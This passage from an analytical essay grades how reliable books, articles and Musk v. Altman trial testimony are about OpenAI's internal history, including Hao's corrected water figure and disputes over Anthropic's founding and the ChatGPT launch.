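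The mistake was easy to notice because the original figures implied that each resident used about 58 liters of water a year, less than a glass a day for drinking, cooking and washing. Hao accepted that such a check would have caught the error and took full responsibility.

Masley still disputes the new figure in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. He put the data center's use at about 0.22 times the city's, which would make the original wrong by a factor of 4,500. The remaining difference is mostly over whether to use the maximum Google could draw or an estimate of what it would draw. Hao kept the maximum because there was no agreed way to reduce it for a building that did not exist yet, and because companies sometimes ask for more water after they have built. That is reasonable because her sentence says "could." In the same correction, she changed a claim that AI might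 "consume" more than a trillion gallons of water a year to say that it might use that much, because data centers and power plants return much of the water they withdraw.

How the wrong water figure got past Hao matters more for the rest of the book than the error itself. In a reply that Masley published, Hao said she and her Chilean collaborator had corroborated the numbers with journalists and organizations that had followed the story for years. Those people may well have been repeating the same document. Hao requires two people or documents behind every scene and number in the book. The water figure had a government document and several people behind it and was still wrong by a factor of a thousand. A false story that went around OpenAI's office could pass the same test if two people repeated it.

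The error also supported her argument that AI companies take resources from poorer communities. Authors tend to check surprising facts less carefully when the facts suit them. The parts of her OpenAI story that best fit her thesis, such as leaders rushing out ChatGPT because of a false rumor, therefore deserve more scrutiny than the parts that complicate it, such as Amodei's enthusiasm for scale.

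But Hao's mistake about the water figure is poor evidence that her OpenAI reporting is wrong. It came from mislabeled units in an official document, not fabrication, and she published her sources and arithmetic and corrected the text. Most of the OpenAI chapters rest on interviews and internal messages, where the typical risks are bad memory, grudges and repeated gossip. The water figure shows how Hao corroborates a claim, but it is almost no help in judging whether Altman misled Amodei.

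### Other objections, and the prizes

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, wrote in an online discussion that Hao was not, in his experience, a reliable source on Anthropic. He was responding to an essay that accused the company's founders of speeding up AI. He gave no example of an error and said he had no time for a detailed reply. He knows Anthropic from the inside, but he also works for the company she criticizes. His remark is more relevant to her claims about Anthropic, including whether it was about to release a chatbot in November 2022, than to her account of OpenAI's earlier decisions.

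Reviewers mostly praised Hao's reporting and objected to her arguments. Transformer called the reporting "exemplary" but thought her polemics undermined it. It accused her of dismissing the idea of AGI because nobody can define intelligence neatly, and of treating catastrophic risks as a distraction. The Economist thought she went too far in comparing AI companies to colonial empires. These complaints matter for her portrait of the safety group, because a writer who finds the group's central fear unconvincing may report its members' actions accurately but describe their motives unfairly, for example by presenting their concern as a kind of religious belief.

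Readers also disagreed about Hagey's book. Transformer's reviewer preferred it to Hao's for its focus, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström liked it much less than that reviewer did. According to Hagey's publisher, The Economist later listed it among the best books of the year so far.

In spring 2026, months after Hao corrected the water figure, *Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for excellence in journalism. Wu called the book "excellent and deeply reported," a line its publisher, Penguin Random House, uses in advertising. Hendrix notes that Wu also praised it as a corrective to journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley. Critics and prize juries can judge whether a book is thorough and well argued, but they do not interview its sources again. Australian Book Review called Hao's scenes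 inside OpenAI "vivid and credible," but a reviewer who has not interviewed the sources can judge only whether the scenes are plausible.

### Before and after ChatGPT

People who spoke before November 30, 2022 did not know that OpenAI would become one of the world's most valuable companies or that its board would try to fire Altman. The early evidence includes Hao's 2020 profile, Shevlane's interviews, the emails, Amodei's notes and the 2022 interviews with Anthropic's founders. Together these support the later story's claims that OpenAI needed a great deal of money, that some researchers wanted to slow the spread of what they had learned, and that Amodei distrusted Altman. But nobody in this early evidence describes the GPT-3 API as a defeat for the safety group.

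That story comes from the later sources. Hao and Warzel interviewed people within days of Altman's firing, and work on both books continued after it, so witnesses could have reinterpreted earlier disputes in light of the crisis and described them in its terms.

Hindsight can also affect which parts of a document get quoted. Amodei wrote his notes years before ChatGPT, but in 2026 Farrow and Marantz chose which of the 200 pages to quote, for an article about whether anyone can trust Altman. Mowshowitz, who is harshly critical of Altman, thought the article mostly fair but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of writing, and would have cut some details that were closer to a gotcha. Farrow and Marantz write that neither Amodei's notes nor Sutskever's memos contain a smoking gun. Each incident could have an innocent explanation, and the case depends on how many there are. Readers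 who see only the selected incidents cannot tell how typical they were.

One test of a witness is whether their story changes as events make it more important. Toner's has been fairly stable. Under oath, she told the same story about ChatGPT as she had in May 2024, in what Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks since the firing. This makes it less likely that she invented the story, but people usually repeat a story the way they first told it in public, so her consistency is not independent confirmation.

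### What the lawsuit confirmed and corrected

*Musk v. Altman* is the closest thing to an outside check on the books, because it forced people to hand over documents and answer hostile questions. It also allows a direct test of Hagey's reporting, because lawyers deposing Sutskever read him two sentences from her March 2025 Wall Street Journal article. According to one, he had been waiting for a moment when the board's makeup would allow the directors to replace Altman. Sutskever said this was correct, and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the other, he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer Altman's firing. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

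Sutskever also testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had. She was right about his plan but, by his account, wrong about his feelings. Two sentences are a small sample, and he may not want to admit that he misjudged his colleagues so badly. But the result is what one would expect from secondhand sources, who usually know what a person did and often guess how the person felt. The same caution applies to passages in both books about what Amodei or Altman was thinking.

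Sutskever is a relatively good witness because much of what he said did not help him. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, yet he stood by his opinion that Altman had lied. He also admitted that his memo relied on claims he had not checked, and said the board's process was rushed.

Sutskever's testimony affects how far to trust other witnesses. *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew's report for The Information, highlights his account of talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic in November 2023, just after Altman's firing. The merger might have put Amodei in charge of both companies. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive of the directors. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders and Toner, the director whose testimony is most often quoted against Altman, briefly considered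 having Amodei's group take over the company it had left. That gives readers a reason to look for other evidence for what they say about 2019 and 2022, though it doesn't make their accounts wrong.

The trial exhibits are most useful when they come from the years in dispute. The June 2019 memo about investors' rights and Altman's October 2022 email about beating Stability AI were both written before the events they help to explain. The trial's most famous exhibits don't come from those years. One is a text exchange from Altman's brief removal in 2023, which Fortune (2026) reported had inspired countless memes. Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange has nothing to do with whether safety staff could affect a release.

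After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive evidence among the documents. The judge said the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe." Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk's lawyer asked Altman in cross-examination whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." OpenAI argued that Musk had sued to damage a competitor of his own AI company.

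Fortune (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and his claims failed for that reason. The jurors didn't have to decide whose account of OpenAI's history to believe, so the verdict supports neither Altman's version of events nor Toner's. The law firm WilmerHale could interview the main participants, including Sutskever, for its earlier inquiry, but OpenAI never released a written report, so that inquiry doesn't settle the matter either.

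### Six claims, graded

The claims below matter most for the dispute over releases. "Secure" means a document or sworn testimony supports the claim and no participant denies it. "Probable" means a witness with direct knowledge supports it, or separate accounts are consistent, but it is unproven. "Open" means only unnamed people support it, or participants contradict one another.

| Claim | Who reports it, and on what basis | Who contradicts it | Grade |
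|---|---|---|---|
| Altman described OpenAI as made up of "tribes" | Hao, from an email to staff; Mann, by name, from memory | Nobody | Secure |
| The Microsoft deal contained terms that Amodei had not accepted | Farrow and Marantz, from Amodei's notes; GeekWire, from a 2019 memo among the court documents; Hao, from interviews | Altman does not remember the confrontation | Secure on Microsoft's power to block a merger; probable on the technology promised |
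| OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper out of concern about AGI | Shevlane, from one senior employee under a pseudonym, before ChatGPT | Nobody | Probable |
| Amodei's group left because of safety | Hao, Hagey and Jin, Roose, and the leavers themselves | Accounts differ on how much was about safety, power or Altman's honesty | Open |
| A false rumor about Anthropic hurried the launch of ChatGPT | Hao, from unnamed sources | Nobody directly; ChatGPT's builders tell the story without it | Open |
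| The outside directors had no notice of ChatGPT | Toner, McCauley and Zilis, in the Musk case | Altman says he had discussed release plans with the board | Secure on the lack of notice; open on whether they would have objected |

The claim about the Microsoft terms is the best example of one that later gained support. Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first being that OpenAI keep its promise to merge with and assist a safer project, and that Altman agreed to that demand. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers. Altman denied that it existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. A memo from the same month, which GeekWire found among the court documents, independently confirms the veto, so Amodei was evidently right about the contract. The memo does not show whether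 Altman had deceived him or had misunderstood his own deal. Hao's related claim, that Altman promised Microsoft more technology than the safety group had understood, still depends mainly on her interviews.

The account of the delayed paper comes from one person, identified only as Cameron, but he had direct knowledge and little to gain. He also played down the delay, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to make his team look responsible. A second witness or a dated draft would raise the account's reliability grade.

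Why Amodei and his colleagues left is still unclear, because there is good evidence for several motives. Amodei's list of demands supports the safety explanation, since he ranked the merger promise first. He also wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," which suggests that trust was a motive too. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which supports Hagey's emphasis on power. In his deposition, Sutskever called those conditions unfair and said Altman should have rejected them, but admitted that he did not know exactly what they were. He was on the other side of that dispute and wrote the memo three years after it ended. Nobody has produced a document in which Amodei or his colleagues explained to one another, at the time, which motive mattered most.

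The ChatGPT rumor has the weakest support of the six accounts. Altman's email about Stability AI makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is true. A single message from November 2022 in which an OpenAI executive mentioned Anthropic's plans would be enough to confirm it.

The claim that the directors did not know about ChatGPT in advance is better supported than most claims about OpenAI's leadership, because it rests on sworn testimony that Altman has not directly contradicted. Farrow and Marantz report that as McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The employee meant Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4, which Altman had left out of many hours of briefings. The directors learned of the test through this chance conversation. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the record that the matter was "completely ignored."
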